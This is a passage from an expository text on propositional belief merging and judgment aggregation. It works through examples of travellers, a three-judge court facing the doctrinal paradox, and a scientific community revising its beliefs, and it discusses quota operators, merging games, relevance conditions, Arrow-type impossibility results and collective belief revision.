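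Both families violate the relevance condition on unrelated topics. If we merge the travellers' beliefs one atom at a time, Pareto and ∇ operators keep ¬b and leave a and c open, which allows four worlds. Merging all the atoms together excludes 101, and the two-world consensus also excludes 000. Someone who accepts the two-world consensus and then finds the station in the north has to conclude that the journey takes under 30 minutes. This amounts to believing Charlie rather than Bob about the journey time because Bob was wrong about the location. The real station is north-west of the centre, so if the journey takes longer than half an hour, the true world is 000, which the two-world consensus has ruled out. The weaker result ¬b is safer because it allows 000, and it also contradicts nobody.

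### Staying within what some source allows

The consensus condition keeps the result from being so narrow that it contradicts a source. A separate postulate, called Disj in *Disjunctive Merging*, requires every world in the result to satisfy at least one source, provided that at least one source is compatible with the constraint. Disj is equivalent to unanimity on formulas, the postulate mentioned in the first section, because every source believes the disjunction of the bases.

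Neither condition implies the other. A result whose only world is 001 satisfies Disj but contradicts Bob. The result ¬(a ∧ b) contradicts nobody, but it violates Disj because it admits 010 and 101, which satisfy none of the travellers' belief bases.

Whether we want Disj depends on what we are merging. If several physicians each prescribe a treatment for the same patient, mixing their prescriptions could be dangerous. If John wants sushi and a film while Mary wants risotto and the theatre, sushi followed by the theatre is a sensible compromise, but Disj would forbid it. For beliefs, Liberatore describes a case that favours Disj, in which one source is completely reliable but nobody knows which. The true world then satisfies that source, so there is no reason to consider worlds that satisfy no source. The same assumption supports the consensus condition, since ruling out any source might rule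 out the reliable one.

Adding the disjunction of the bases to the constraint before using the Hamming sum is one way to try to obtain Disj, but in general the modified operator no longer satisfies all the IC postulates. For the travellers it still returns 000 and 001, so the result is no better for Bob.

Quota operators are a simpler solution. If the sources and the constraint are jointly consistent, a quota operator returns their conjunction. Otherwise it returns every permitted world that satisfies at least k sources. The last column of the travellers' table is enough to run it:

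- With k = 1, the result is 000, 001, 011, 100 or 110, as in basic merging.
- With k = 2, it is 001, which contradicts Bob.
- With k = 3, no world qualifies and the result is inconsistent.

The last case shows why quota operators violate IC1. They also violate IC6, but they satisfy the other seven postulates, and they satisfy Disj whenever k is at least 1. Returning the constraint when no world reaches the quota would restore IC1, but Disj and IC5 would then fail. However, quota operators are strategy-proof by all three standards of gain described earlier, and deciding what follows from their results is easier than for the Hamming sum.

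A fixed quota keeps any view with enough supporters, however many people disagree. If one more traveller shared Bob's beliefs, a quota of 2 would return 001, 100 or 110 and contradict nobody. A quota can also be a proportion, such as half of the sources, and then the number of people who disagree matters. If six people, including Bob, held his opinion and only Alice and Charlie disagreed, a world would need four supporters, and only Bob's two worlds would have that many.

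Choosing the highest quota that some world can reach gives the drastic operator, which satisfies all nine postulates. GMIN uses distances to choose among the worlds that reach this quota, so it never yields fewer conclusions than the drastic operator. In the committee example it reduced four worlds to two, while for the travellers both operators return 001. But choosing by distance also removes most of GMIN's resistance to lying. The third standard measures the share of worlds that satisfy the source, and by that standard GMIN with the Hamming distance is strategy-proof only if every base has a single model.

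### Conceding in rounds

The operators so far compute a result in one step. In *Belief base merging as a game*, Konieczny (2004) instead merges beliefs in rounds. In each round, a choice function selects the losing sources, and a weakening function replaces their beliefs with weaker ones. The game ends when the sources' beliefs are consistent with one another and with the constraint, and the result is the conjunction of those beliefs.

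The sources furthest from the rest are a natural choice of losers. Dilation, a mild form of weakening, makes a source also accept every world that differs on one atom from a world it already accepts. The game runs as follows for the travellers.

1. The distance between two bases is the smallest distance between their worlds. It is 1 for Alice and Bob, 0 for Alice and Charlie, and 2 for Bob and Charlie. Bob's total is 3, Charlie's 2 and Alice's 1, so Bob loses. His beliefs weaken from a ∧ ¬c to a ∨ ¬c.
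2. The three are still inconsistent, because Alice and Charlie agree only on 001, which Bob rejects. Bob and Charlie are now at distance 1 from each other and 0 from Alice, so both lose. Bob now accepts every world, and Charlie's beliefs weaken to ¬a ∨ c.
3. The beliefs are consistent. Their conjunction is ¬a ∧ ¬b, the same as the Hamming sum's result.

Bob has conceded everything, yet the result still contradicts his original beliefs. Choosing the losers differently doesn't help him. If the losers are those with the largest single distance, Bob and Charlie both concede in the first round and the result is 000. If everyone concedes in every round, the result is 000, 010 or 101, which contradicts Charlie too. Under another rule Konieczny considers, the losers are the sources whose largest consistent group of allies is smallest. Bob then concedes alone, and afterwards all three concede together.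 The result contains five worlds, 000, 001, 010, 011 and 101, but neither of Bob's.

All these games satisfy IC0 to IC3, IC7 and IC8, so the argument about IC8 applies to them, and a game that never contradicted anyone would return at least five worlds here. IC4 holds for the particular games that Konieczny defines, but IC6 generally fails. Konieczny defends the games by arguing that the IC postulates describe an ideal, while the games are closer to how real groups settle disagreements, where people with unusual opinions come under pressure to give way. That is a fair description of a negotiation, but it justifies believing the result only if unusual opinions are also more likely to be wrong.

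The games are a restricted form of an earlier negotiation model by Richard Booth. In Booth's model, the losers can depend on the whole history of the negotiation, so sources could take turns losing, and two sources with the same beliefs can be treated differently. Konieczny forbids both, so that only the content of a source's beliefs determines whether they must be weakened.

Gauwin, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *Conciliation through Iterated Belief Merging*, aim for actual agreement. The group merges its beliefs, each member revises their beliefs in light of the result, and the process repeats. In one version members give priority to their own beliefs, and in the other to the group's. Neither version guarantees agreement. With the Hamming sum for merging and Dalal's operator for revision, Bob moves to 100 in the first version and stays there. In the second he moves to 000, accepting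 that the station is in the north-west, but Charlie moves to 001 and the two never agree on the journey time.

### Relaxing a claim to a similar one

Dilation treats every change of one atom as an equally small concession. *An Inconsistency-Tolerant Approach to Information Merging Based on Proposition Relaxation* (Schockaert and Prade, 2010) takes the atoms' meanings into account. In its example, one source claims that John lives in Gainesville, Florida, and another that he lives in the city of Atlanta. The first source may have confused Gainesville, Florida, with one of the Gainesvilles in Georgia, Texas or Virginia. The second may have written "Atlanta" for the metropolitan area or for the still larger statistical region around it. The most natural conclusion is that John lives in Gainesville, Georgia, which lies in that larger region.

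To compute this, the method assigns each atom a series of growing sets of similar atoms. At level 0, the set contains only the atom itself. At level 1, "Atlanta" extends to the metropolitan area and "Gainesville, Florida" to any of the four towns, but the claims still conflict. At level 2, "Atlanta" extends to the statistical region, and the claims no longer conflict. The merging stops at the lowest level that restores consistency.

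The result contradicts what each source said, so it violates the consensus condition and Disj. Yet it is more informative than the disjunction "Gainesville, Florida, or Atlanta" and arguably more faithful to both sources. It depends on information that no belief base contains, which has to come from an expert, a taxonomy or, in this case, a gazetteer.

Relaxing every claim to the same level can weaken claims that have nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose the Atlanta source claims only that John or Mary lives in Atlanta, and the Gainesville source adds that Mary lives in New York City. Relaxing to level 2 again places John in Gainesville, Georgia, but it also weakens the claim about Mary to say only that she lives in the wider New York region. To avoid this, Schockaert and Prade start from the most relaxed claims and then add back as many of the stricter ones as consistency allows, which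 restores the claim that Mary lives in the city.

Relaxation also depends on wording, since {a ∨ b, ¬b} and {a, ¬b} are equivalent but relax differently. To prevent this, the method first rewrites each base as the strongest "or" statements that follow from it. If even the highest level of relaxation leaves a conflict, Schockaert and Prade conclude that some source is really wrong and fall back on a standard method such as the Hamming distance. Bob's case may need this fallback because, although "under 30 minutes" can be relaxed to "about 30 minutes", a station well north of the centre isn't nearly in the south.

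### Counting the conclusions

Without such extra information, we can measure exactly how much weaker the result becomes when it respects more sources by counting the statements that follow from it. Three atoms give eight worlds, and so 2⁸ = 256 statements that differ in meaning. A statement follows from a result with n worlds if it is true in all n of them. It can be true or false in each of the other 8 − n worlds, so 2⁸⁻ⁿ statements follow. Each additional world in the result halves that number.

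| Method | Worlds | Statements implied | Contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMAX | 000 | 128 | Bob, Charlie |
| GMIN, or a quota of 2 | 001 | 128 | Bob |
| Hamming sum | 000, 001 | 64 | Bob |
| ∇ with GMIN | 001, 100 | 64 | Nobody |
| Pareto, Hamming distance | 000, 001, 100 | 32 | Nobody |
| Pareto, one atom at a time | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 16 | Nobody |
| Quota of 1 | 000, 001, 011, 100, 110 | 8 | Nobody |
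| Total distance at most 3 | All but 110 and 111 | 4 | Nobody |
| Full meet | All eight | 1 | Nobody |

Adding worlds to a result never creates a conflict with a source and never adds a conclusion. The smallest number of worlds that contradicts nobody in a group therefore never falls as the group grows. For Alice and Charlie, the minimum is one world, which implies 128 statements. Adding Bob raises the minimum to two, so the result implies at most 64.

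This limit applies to the best available result, not to every pair of methods, so a weak result can still contradict someone. The Hamming sum implies as many statements as the two-world consensus but contradicts Bob, and the fourth game above returns five worlds, none of them Bob's.

Requiring the result to respect every source rules out exactly the conclusions that some source denies. As with pooling, one dissenter can therefore keep a question open, however many others agree. That is reasonable if the dissenter has to accept the result before the group can act on it, but it works poorly when the group is trying to find a station. In the extreme case, eight people each believe a different one of the eight worlds, and the only consensus rules out none of them.

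## A three-judge court: which information may count towards which question

A court has to reach a verdict, so it can't leave a disputed question open. In an example by Kornhauser and Sager, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. Let p mean that the contract forbade the defendant to do something, q that the defendant did it, and r that the defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when there was both an obligation and a breach, so the constraint μ is r ↔ (p ∧ q).

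| | Obligation (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers follow the legal rule, but the majority's answers break it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the reasons and derive the verdict from them, but not if they vote directly on the verdict. According to *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016), much of the legal literature on the paradox is about when a court should use which procedure. Judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can combine yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions, grew out of this problem.

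### Merging the three opinions

The rule permits four worlds. Their Hamming distances from the judges' opinions are as follows.

| World (p, q, r) | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority's answer, 110, would have a total distance of 3, but the rule excludes it. The Hamming sum, GMAX, GMIN and the drastic operator all return the three judges' opinions. The merged base implies that at least one of the two conditions holds, but it leaves the verdict open, so the court would still need a way to break the tie.

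The tie arises only because r counts as a separate atom. If we describe each opinion by p and q alone, the totals are 2 for 11, 3 for 10 and 01, and 4 for 00, so the defendant is liable. Duddy and Piggins criticised the Hamming distance for this kind of double counting in 2012. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about r only because they disagree about q, yet the Hamming distance between them is 2. Duddy and Piggins count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one opinion into the other. This puts 111 and 100 at distance 1. The totals become 2 for 111, 3 for 100 and 010, and 4 for 000, so the defendant is again liable. Their objection is convincing here, because a judge who applies the rule correctly adds no evidence by also stating the verdict.

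### Deciding each question separately

Voting question by question satisfies independence, which means that the group's answer to a question depends only on the individual answers to that question. Independence makes some lies pointless. When the court votes on the reasons, judge 2 can prevent a finding of liability by falsely denying the obligation, because p then loses two to one. If the group's verdict depended only on the judges' stated verdicts, a false answer about p could not affect it.

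Merging operators violate independence. Suppose judge 2 becomes convinced that there was a breach and changes from 100 to 111. The votes on p are still yes, yes and no, but the Hamming sum now returns only 111, so the court's answer on p changes from open to yes.

Dietrich and List (2006), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved how restrictive independence is. They combine it with three other conditions:

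- The procedure accepts every combination of consistent and complete individual opinions.
- The group's opinion is always consistent and complete.
- If everyone accepts a statement, the group accepts it.

They prove that only a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one fixed person's opinion, satisfies all four conditions when the agenda (the set of statements under discussion) is strongly connected. Strong connection has two parts. First, a chain of conditional entailments must lead from any statement to any other. A statement s conditionally entails t if s implies t with the help of further statements that are compatible both with s and with the denial of t. Second, the agenda must contain a minimal contradictory set of at least three statements, where "minimal" means that removing any one statement makes the set consistent. It must also contain a minimal contradictory set that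 becomes consistent if we negate an even number of its members.

Rankings of three options meet both requirements. The statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x" cannot all be true, but any two of them can, and reversing two of the three restores consistency. Arrow's voting theorem for rankings without ties is therefore a special case.

The proof has two steps. A set of people is decisive for a statement if the group accepts the statement when exactly those people accept it. Suppose C is decisive for s, and s together with some statements Y implies t. Suppose also that everyone accepts Y, the members of C accept s and t, and everyone else rejects both. The group accepts s because C is decisive for it, and accepts Y because everyone does, so it has to accept t. C is therefore decisive for t too, and repeating this argument along the chains shows that C is decisive for every statement.

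For the second step, let x, y and z belong to a minimal contradictory set whose other members everyone accepts, and let C and D be two decisive sets. People in both sets reject only z, people in C but not D reject only y, and people outside C reject only x. The group accepts x because everyone in C does. It accepts y because everyone in D does, and the condition about negating an even number of statements guarantees that extra supporters cannot turn acceptance into rejection. The group must then reject z, which only the people in both C and D reject, so the overlap of two decisive sets is decisive. For any person, either that person alone or everyone else together is decisive. Repeatedly taking overlaps therefore leaves a decisive set of one person.

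The 2026 paper *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* uses similar connectedness conditions for statements about what is possible or necessary.

The court's agenda does not meet these requirements, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as an example. We can derive ¬r from ¬p, and ¬q from ¬r together with p, but no chain leads from a denial to p, q or r. Dietrich and List make the same point about the structurally equivalent agenda of a, b and a → b.

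Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, show that independence permits the court only oligarchies if every consistent opinion can be the group's result and additional support for a statement never makes the group reject it. In an oligarchy, the group accepts each of p, q and r exactly when every member of a fixed subgroup accepts it. If all three judges belong to the subgroup, the result is 000. This is consistent, because everyone accepts p ∧ q exactly when everyone accepts p and everyone accepts q. But the group then rejects both the obligation and the breach, although two judges accept each, and 000 is the only permitted world that the Hamming sum rules out. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) describes the available procedures as few and unnatural.

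If the law changes slightly, so that liability requires a valid contract and either of two kinds of breach, a ∧ (b ∨ c), even these are ruled out and only dictatorships remain.

Merging operators can leave questions open, but this alone wouldn't let them avoid the impossibility results. Gärdenfors, and later Dokow and Holzman, showed that procedures satisfying independence and unanimity are still oligarchic, in a weaker sense, even if opinions may be incomplete. Merging avoids these results because it gives up independence.

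### Letting the reasons count towards the verdict

Independence is implausible for connected questions, since a judge's view on the breach bears on liability. But dropping it altogether would let opinions on an unrelated case influence the verdict. In *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016) therefore propose a weaker condition, agenda separability, which requires that deciding logically independent sets of questions separately does not change the result. It is the counterpart of the earlier relevance condition for unrelated topics. Some known procedures violate agenda separability, including the Young rule, which removes as few judges as possible to make the majority's answers consistent. Removing a judge because of a conflict in one case also removes that judge's votes in another.

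Separability places no restriction on the court, whose three questions are all connected. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, provides a condition that does. The user first specifies which statements are relevant to which, and the group's view on a statement may then depend only on individual opinions about statements relevant to it. The only restriction is that a person's opinions on the relevant statements must settle their opinion on the statement itself. (Parikh's axiom (P) instead derives relevance from how an agent's beliefs split.)

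| Relevant to a statement | What the condition requires |
| --- | --- |
| Only the statement itself | Ordinary independence |
| All statements on the same topic | A separate decision on each topic |
| Its premises | A decision based on reasons |
| Every statement | Nothing |

For the court, the natural choice is to treat only p as relevant to p, only q as relevant to q, and both p and q as relevant to r. Voting on the reasons and deriving the verdict satisfies the condition. The Hamming sum still violates it, because judge 2's change of mind about the breach affected the court's view on the obligation. Voting directly on liability satisfies the condition for r, since each judge's verdict follows from that judge's views on p and q. However, the resulting verdict can contradict the majority's findings on the reasons, which rules this method out.

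Dietrich extends the reasons-first procedure to longer arguments. The group votes first on the statements that have no premises. It then considers the others in order of priority, accepting or rejecting each as the earlier decisions require and voting only if they leave it open. In Dietrich and List's example, a committee considers whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold (a), whether exceeding it would cause global warming (a → b), and whether there will be global warming (b). If the committee rejects a but accepts a → b, these decisions don't settle b, so it has to vote on b. Different people may vote on different questions, such as contract lawyers on the obligation and accountants on the breach.

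These procedures always give consistent results if two conditions hold. Relevance must be transitive, so that a premise of a premise also counts as relevant, and separate lines of argument must be logically independent. Nehring and Puppe give an example in which the second condition fails. The defendant has signed two contracts, and everyone agrees that if the first is valid, the second is too. If one panel of experts assesses the first contract and another panel the second, the court may find that only the first is valid.

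Deciding by reasons can also overrule a unanimous verdict. Suppose liability requires three conditions, and each of three judges accepts a different pair of them. All three judges find the defendant not liable, but two of the three accept each condition, so a court that decides by reasons finds the defendant liable. If the verdict is an atom, the Hamming sum returns the judges' three opinions, none of which includes liability. If we describe the opinions by the conditions alone, the Hamming sum also finds the defendant liable.

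Dietrich accepts such results and requires the group to respect unanimity only on statements that have a single explanation. In the original case, liability has one explanation, that p and q are both true. A denial of liability has three, because p, q or both may be false, so judges who agree on the verdict may disagree about the reasons. The restriction is reasonable for a court that has to justify its verdict, but less so if each judge is reliable about the verdict and often wrong about individual conditions.

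### When the impossibility returns

A wider notion of relevance does not always avoid impossibility. Dietrich's impossibility theorems also rely on chains of conditional entailments, in which one statement entails another with the help of further statements. But here those further statements must be compatible with every possible explanation of the first statement and of the denial of the second. The more statements are relevant to one another, the fewer such entailments exist. If the reasons count as relevant to the verdict, the court's agenda has only trivial ones, so the theorems don't apply.

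They do apply to a group that estimates inflation and two quantities that determine it, provided that each estimate is relevant only to estimates of the same variable. When everyone accepts the same equation, the theorem guarantees only that some member can stop the group from adopting a value that all the others accept. This is a mild restriction. If inflation is the sum of the two quantities, the group can average the estimates of each variable and remain consistent. Every member can then block a value in this way, because one different estimate shifts the average.

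Dietrich proves that if the group must also choose between two rival equations, only dictatorships satisfy the relevance and unanimity conditions. Suppose two members estimate both x and y at 1 and believe that inflation is x + y, which gives 2. A third also estimates both at 1 but believes that inflation is x + 2y, which gives 3. The average estimates are 1 for x, 1 for y and 7/3 for inflation, but the majority's equation gives 2 for inflation, so the group's judgments are inconsistent. The group can avoid this inconsistency by treating inflation as a conclusion and calculating it from the average estimates of x and y and the majority's equation.

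### Worlds that the constraint excludes

Relevance restricts which opinions count towards a question. A separate issue is whether worlds excluded by the constraint should influence the result. All three judges' opinions obey the legal rule, so the choice makes no difference to the court. But a belief base can allow worlds that the constraint excludes, and distance-based operators normally use them.

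Suppose one source believes a, another believes b, and the constraint is that a and b are not both true. The first source allows the worlds 10 and 11, and the second allows 01 and 11. The table compares the Hamming sums when we use all these worlds with the sums when we first remove 11 from both bases.

| Permitted world | All worlds used | 11 removed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
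| 01 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 00 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

With all worlds, the result is that exactly one of a and b is true. After the removal, 00 ties with the other two, and the result is just the constraint. The GMAX result changes more, from "exactly one" to "neither", because 00 now has distances 1 and 1 while the others have 2 and 0.

*Belief base rationalization for propositional merging* (Schwind, Konieczny and Marquis, 2018) calls this removal "rationalising" the bases. An earlier version with the same title (Konieczny, Marquis and Schwind, 2011) supports it with an example. A bulb is lit exactly when its two switches are in the same position, and it is now lit. One source says that the first switch is off, and another says that both are on. The Hamming sum selects "both on", because this contradicts the first source about one switch, while "both off" contradicts the second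 source about two. But given that the bulb is lit, the first source's claim implies that both switches are off. After rationalisation the two possibilities tie, so the second source no longer wins just because it mentioned both switches.

Rationalisation can also add conclusions. Alice believes that Lyon is north of Aix-en-Provence and Aix is north of Marseille, while Bob believes that Aix is the southernmost of the three. Each comparison between two cities is an atom, and the constraint is that "north of" is transitive. The ordinary Hamming sum yields only the conclusion that Lyon is north of Aix. If we first remove the impossible worlds from Alice's base, it also yields the conclusion that Lyon is north of Marseille, which Alice's beliefs imply and Bob doesn't deny.

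In the example with a and b, however, the tie with 00 is a defect, because both sources are wrong in 00 and only one is wrong in 10. After rationalisation, the source that believes a also believes ¬b, so 01 contradicts it on two atoms even though ¬b was only a consequence of a. This is the same double counting as in the court. The drastic operator avoids it and returns exactly one of a and b in both cases.

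### The only operator that ignores excluded worlds

Schwind and colleagues state the requirement as a postulate, Ind:

Δμ(K₁, …, Kₙ) ≡ Δμ(K₁ ∧ μ, …, Kₙ ∧ μ).

A base that contradicts μ becomes inconsistent when we add μ to it, and the merging then ignores that base.

Rationalising first and then applying an IC operator preserves IC0 to IC6 but can violate IC7 and IC8, which concern changing constraints. Suppose one source believes ¬a and another believes a. With no constraint, the Hamming sum selects all four worlds over a and b. If the constraint is a ∨ b, the first base becomes ¬a ∧ b, and the result is b. This violates IC7, which requires the result to keep the world where a is true and b is false, since it was selected before and the constraint still permits it. The violation is a fault because the second source may be right about a, and then nothing supports b.

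Schwind and colleagues prove that the drastic operator, which selects the permitted worlds that satisfy the most sources, is the only operator that satisfies Ind and all the IC postulates. A constraint that permits only two worlds, w and v, shows why. After rationalisation, each source believes w, believes v, allows both, or is ignored because it allowed neither. By IC2, IC5 and IC6, sources that allow both have no effect. By IC4, one source for w and one for v produce a tie, so opposing sources cancel out in pairs, and by IC6 any surplus decides the result. World w therefore beats v exactly when it satisfies more sources. By the ranking theorem in the first section, such comparisons determine the whole operator.

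In 2014, Marquis and Schwind characterised the same operator differently, as the only IC operator whose results don't depend on the choice of atoms. In the court, it returns the three judges' opinions whether or not r is an atom. But in the hospital example, the drastic operator dropped a conclusion about diabetes because of a dispute about an allergy. So no operator can satisfy all of IC0 to IC8, Ind and the relevance condition for unrelated topics.

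A less drastic version of Ind repairs the bases that contradict the constraint μ instead of ignoring them. Merging must give the same result if each source first revises its beliefs by μ, and each source may use a different AGM operator. For IC operators, the only revision operator that satisfies this requirement is trivial revision, which replaces a contradictory base with μ. The merging then still has no information from that source, so this version is as drastic as Ind.

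A third version, which uses belief update, conflicts with IC2. Update changes each of a source's possible worlds separately. Suppose the constraint permits only 10 and 01. If a single source allows 10 and 00, IC2 requires the result 10, so update must move 00 to 10. If the source instead allows 01 and 00, update must move 00 to 01. Update can't do both, because how it moves 00 doesn't depend on which other worlds the source allows.

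In 2017, Díaz and Pino Pérez proposed a weaker condition, which the Hamming sum satisfies. As Schwind and colleagues state it, two profiles must yield the same result under μ if, for μ and every stricter constraint, each source in one profile would revise its beliefs in the same way as its counterpart in the other. Under this condition, excluded worlds may influence how a source ranks the permitted ones.

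### Laws and norms

Whether excluded worlds should count depends on why the constraint excludes them. A law of nature or a definition rules out worlds that can't be actual. Anyone who places Lyon north of Aix and Aix north of Marseille is committed to placing Lyon north of Marseille, and rationalisation only makes this commitment explicit.

A norm forbids the group from choosing some worlds that are possible. Suppose a council can build a playground (a) or a car park (b) on a site, but planning rules forbid building both. A resident who wants the playground may not object to the car park. Rationalising this view would add an objection that the resident never made, and under GMAX the council would then build neither. Schwind and colleagues argue mainly from physical laws but don't restrict their postulates to such laws, and Ind is too strong for cases like this one.

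The court's legal rule is a norm, but it can function like a law if all the judges accept it. Nehring and Puppe describe such constraints as a background consensus that binds individuals as well as the group. Under such a consensus, if a judge finds an obligation and a breach but states no verdict, the court can safely add that the defendant is liable.

The difference matters when a judge rejects the legal rule. Suppose two judges find both an obligation and a breach but refuse to hold the defendant liable (110), while a third finds neither (000). Under Ind, the court ignores the first two judges and adopts the third's opinion. The Hamming sum returns 100 or 010, so it also denies liability and accepts either the obligation or the breach, but not both. However, the first two judges objected only to the law. Voting on the reasons preserves both of their findings, and the legal rule then makes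 the defendant liable.

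## A scientific community that learns something new: merging before or after revision

In the earlier cases, the sources' beliefs stayed fixed while the group merged them. Members of a scientific community also learn, and one discovery can contradict what they all believe. *Collective Belief Revision* (Aravanis, 2023) gives the example of six gigantic galaxies that the James Webb Space Telescope discovered in the early universe, which had formed faster than experts thought possible. After such a discovery, each expert has to revise their beliefs, and the community's collective view changes too.

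The community can work out its new view in two ways. It can merge its members' old beliefs and revise the result, or each member can revise first and the community can merge the revised beliefs. In 2010, David Westlund proposed a Principle of Collective Change, under which the two ways must agree. Westlund applied it to adding and removing beliefs, and Aravanis restates it for revision. Let ∗₁, …, ∗ₙ be the members' revision operators, all of which satisfy the AGM postulates. The principle holds if there is one AGM operator ∗ such that

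Δ(K₁, …, Kₙ) ∗ φ ≡ Δ(K₁ ∗₁ φ, …, Kₙ ∗ₙ φ)

for every profile and every statement φ that contradicts all the bases in it. (Δ has no subscript because there is no integrity constraint.) The community must therefore change its mind as a single rational agent would, starting from the merged base.

### Why the principle fails

Aravanis proves that no merging operator can guarantee the principle if it joins the bases whenever they are consistent with one another, as IC2 requires. The proof needs only two members and the four worlds over the atoms a and b. On learning ¬a, Member 1, who believes a ∧ b, would leave b open. Member 2 would conclude ¬a ∧ b if it had believed a ∧ b, but ¬a ∧ ¬b if it had believed only a. The AGM postulates allow this difference because they don't connect the revisions of different bases.

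| Member 2 believes | Merged before the news | Member 1 after ¬a | Member 2 after ¬a | Merged after the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a ∧ b | a ∧ b | ¬a | ¬a ∧ b | ¬a ∧ b |
| a | a ∧ b | ¬a | ¬a ∧ ¬b | ¬a ∧ ¬b |

Both rows have the same merged base before the news, so a single operator ∗ must revise it to the same result in both. But the principle requires two different results, so it cannot be guaranteed for all IC operators or for the methods that select maximal consistent subsets.

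An operator that keeps only the beliefs common to all members doesn't join consistent bases, but it too can give different results depending on whether merging comes before or after revision. Suppose that on learning φ, member 1 would move from K to world w and from K′ to world v, while member 2 would move from K to v and from K′ to w. If member 1 holds K and member 2 holds K′, both end up at w. If they swap beliefs, both end up at v. Their common beliefs before learning φ are the same in both cases, so merging first gives a single result, which can't match both w and v.

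"Radical" operators drop every belief that all members share, apart from tautologies. They violate the principle in every community, because all members believe φ after revising and the operator then drops it. Aravanis defends such operators with an example in which one source believes a and ¬b, another believes a → b and ¬b, and the result is b. There seems to be little reason to accept b when both sources deny it, so ruling out these operators is a small loss. A dictatorship satisfies the principle trivially, since only one member's beliefs count.

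### Uniform revision

The principle can be satisfied if all members revise their beliefs in the same way. Areces and Becher developed uniform revision, in which the same fixed ranking of all worlds applies to every belief base. An agent moves the worlds that satisfy its current beliefs to the top and leaves the others in their fixed order. Any two agents whose beliefs contradict φ therefore reach the same new beliefs after revising by φ.

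Aravanis proves that the principle then holds for the operator that keeps common beliefs and for any operator that always selects one member's base. It also holds for operators that join consistent bases, if they keep every belief that all members share. The merged base then contradicts φ whenever every member's base does, so revising the merged base by φ gives the same result H as revising each member's base. Merging several copies of H also gives H.

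The Hamming sum does not meet the condition about shared beliefs. Suppose three members believe 100, 010 and 001, and then learn that a, b and c are all true or all false. If the community merges first, the Hamming sum gives 000, which is consistent with the new information, so revision leaves it unchanged. But if the members revise first and the fixed ranking puts 111 above 000, they all move to 111, and merging then gives 111.

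Aravanis considers a uniform view plausible in a small scientific committee but a strong requirement in a diverse community. Uniform revision also makes members give up too many beliefs. In one of Aravanis's examples, three members believe 111, 011 and 101, where the digits are the truth values of a, b and c. When they learn ¬c, all three move to 010, so the first member gives up a because of information about c. Parikh's axiom (P) would require the first member to move to 110 and the second to 010. Uniform revision can't satisfy (P) because it gives both members the same result.

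### Whether the principle is reasonable

Aravanis also argues that the principle is undesirable, with an example of two boards, each with six directors. On one board, all six believe 000, while on the other, two believe 000, two believe 001 and two believe 010. The Hamming sum gives 000 for both boards. Everyone then learns a. Directors who believed 000 move to 100, and the others move to 111. Merging afterwards gives 100 for the united board and 111 for the divided one, where four of the six directors now believe 111. The principle would require both boards to reach the same view, although their members now believe different things.

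The same problem arises when everyone uses Dalal's operator, which moves to the closest worlds, so it doesn't depend on some of these directors changing their minds about b on learning a, which may seem odd. Suppose one researcher believes ¬a ∧ (b ↔ c) and another believes ¬b ∧ (a ↔ c). Together their beliefs imply 000. Both then learn a ∧ b. If they revise first, each keeps their equivalence and concludes c, so merging afterwards gives 111. If they merge first, the base 000 doesn't record that ¬c depended on these equivalences, so Dalal's operator keeps ¬c and returns 110, although both researchers have a reason to believe c. Two researchers who had both believed 000 would have the same merged base but would reach 110 by revising first, so no single operator ∗ on the merged base can match the results of revising first for both pairs.

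A community that still has its members' individual beliefs should therefore let them revise first. It must also impose the discovery as a constraint when it merges their revised beliefs. Suppose three researchers believe 000 and learn that at least one atom is true, and each suspects a different one. They now believe 100, 010 and 001. Without a constraint, the Hamming sum returns 000, which contradicts the discovery that all three accept. With a ∨ b ∨ c as the constraint, the merged result is that exactly one atom is true.

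Aravanis proposes two other criteria, which use φ as a constraint:

- **CP1.** Δφ(K₁, …, Kₙ) ≡ Δ(K₁, …, Kₙ) ∗ φ.
- **CP2.** If φ contradicts every base, Δφ(K₁, …, Kₙ) ≡ Δ(K₁ ∗₁ φ, …, Kₙ ∗ₙ φ).

Together they imply the Principle of Collective Change. CP1 holds for a single source, because merging is then revision, but Aravanis shows that it can fail for larger groups. For example, suppose all three members of one group believe 00, while in a second group two members believe 00 and one believes 01. The Hamming sum, GMAX and GMIN all give 00 for both groups. Under the constraint a ∨ b, the first group concludes that exactly one atom is true and the second concludes 01. The dissenter's belief becomes useful once the new information has refuted the majority, but CP1 would forbid the group from taking this into account.

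Aravanis proves that CP2 can hold, but gives only an extreme case, in which the members use trivial revision and the community uses full meet merging. The drastic operator would also work with trivial revision, since no world that satisfies φ satisfies any member's old beliefs. In both cases the community ends up believing only the discovery.

### Merging whole rankings

A merged base doesn't record how the members would respond to new information. An epistemic state does, because it includes a ranking of all worlds. If these rankings are numerical, merging before revision can give the same result as merging after it. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, like Meyer's epistemic states, number the worlds by implausibility. When an agent learns φ, it lowers the numbers of all φ-worlds by the same amount, so that the most plausible of them gets 0. It also shifts the numbers of all other worlds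 by a single amount, so that the most plausible of those gets a number d, which expresses how firmly the agent accepts φ.

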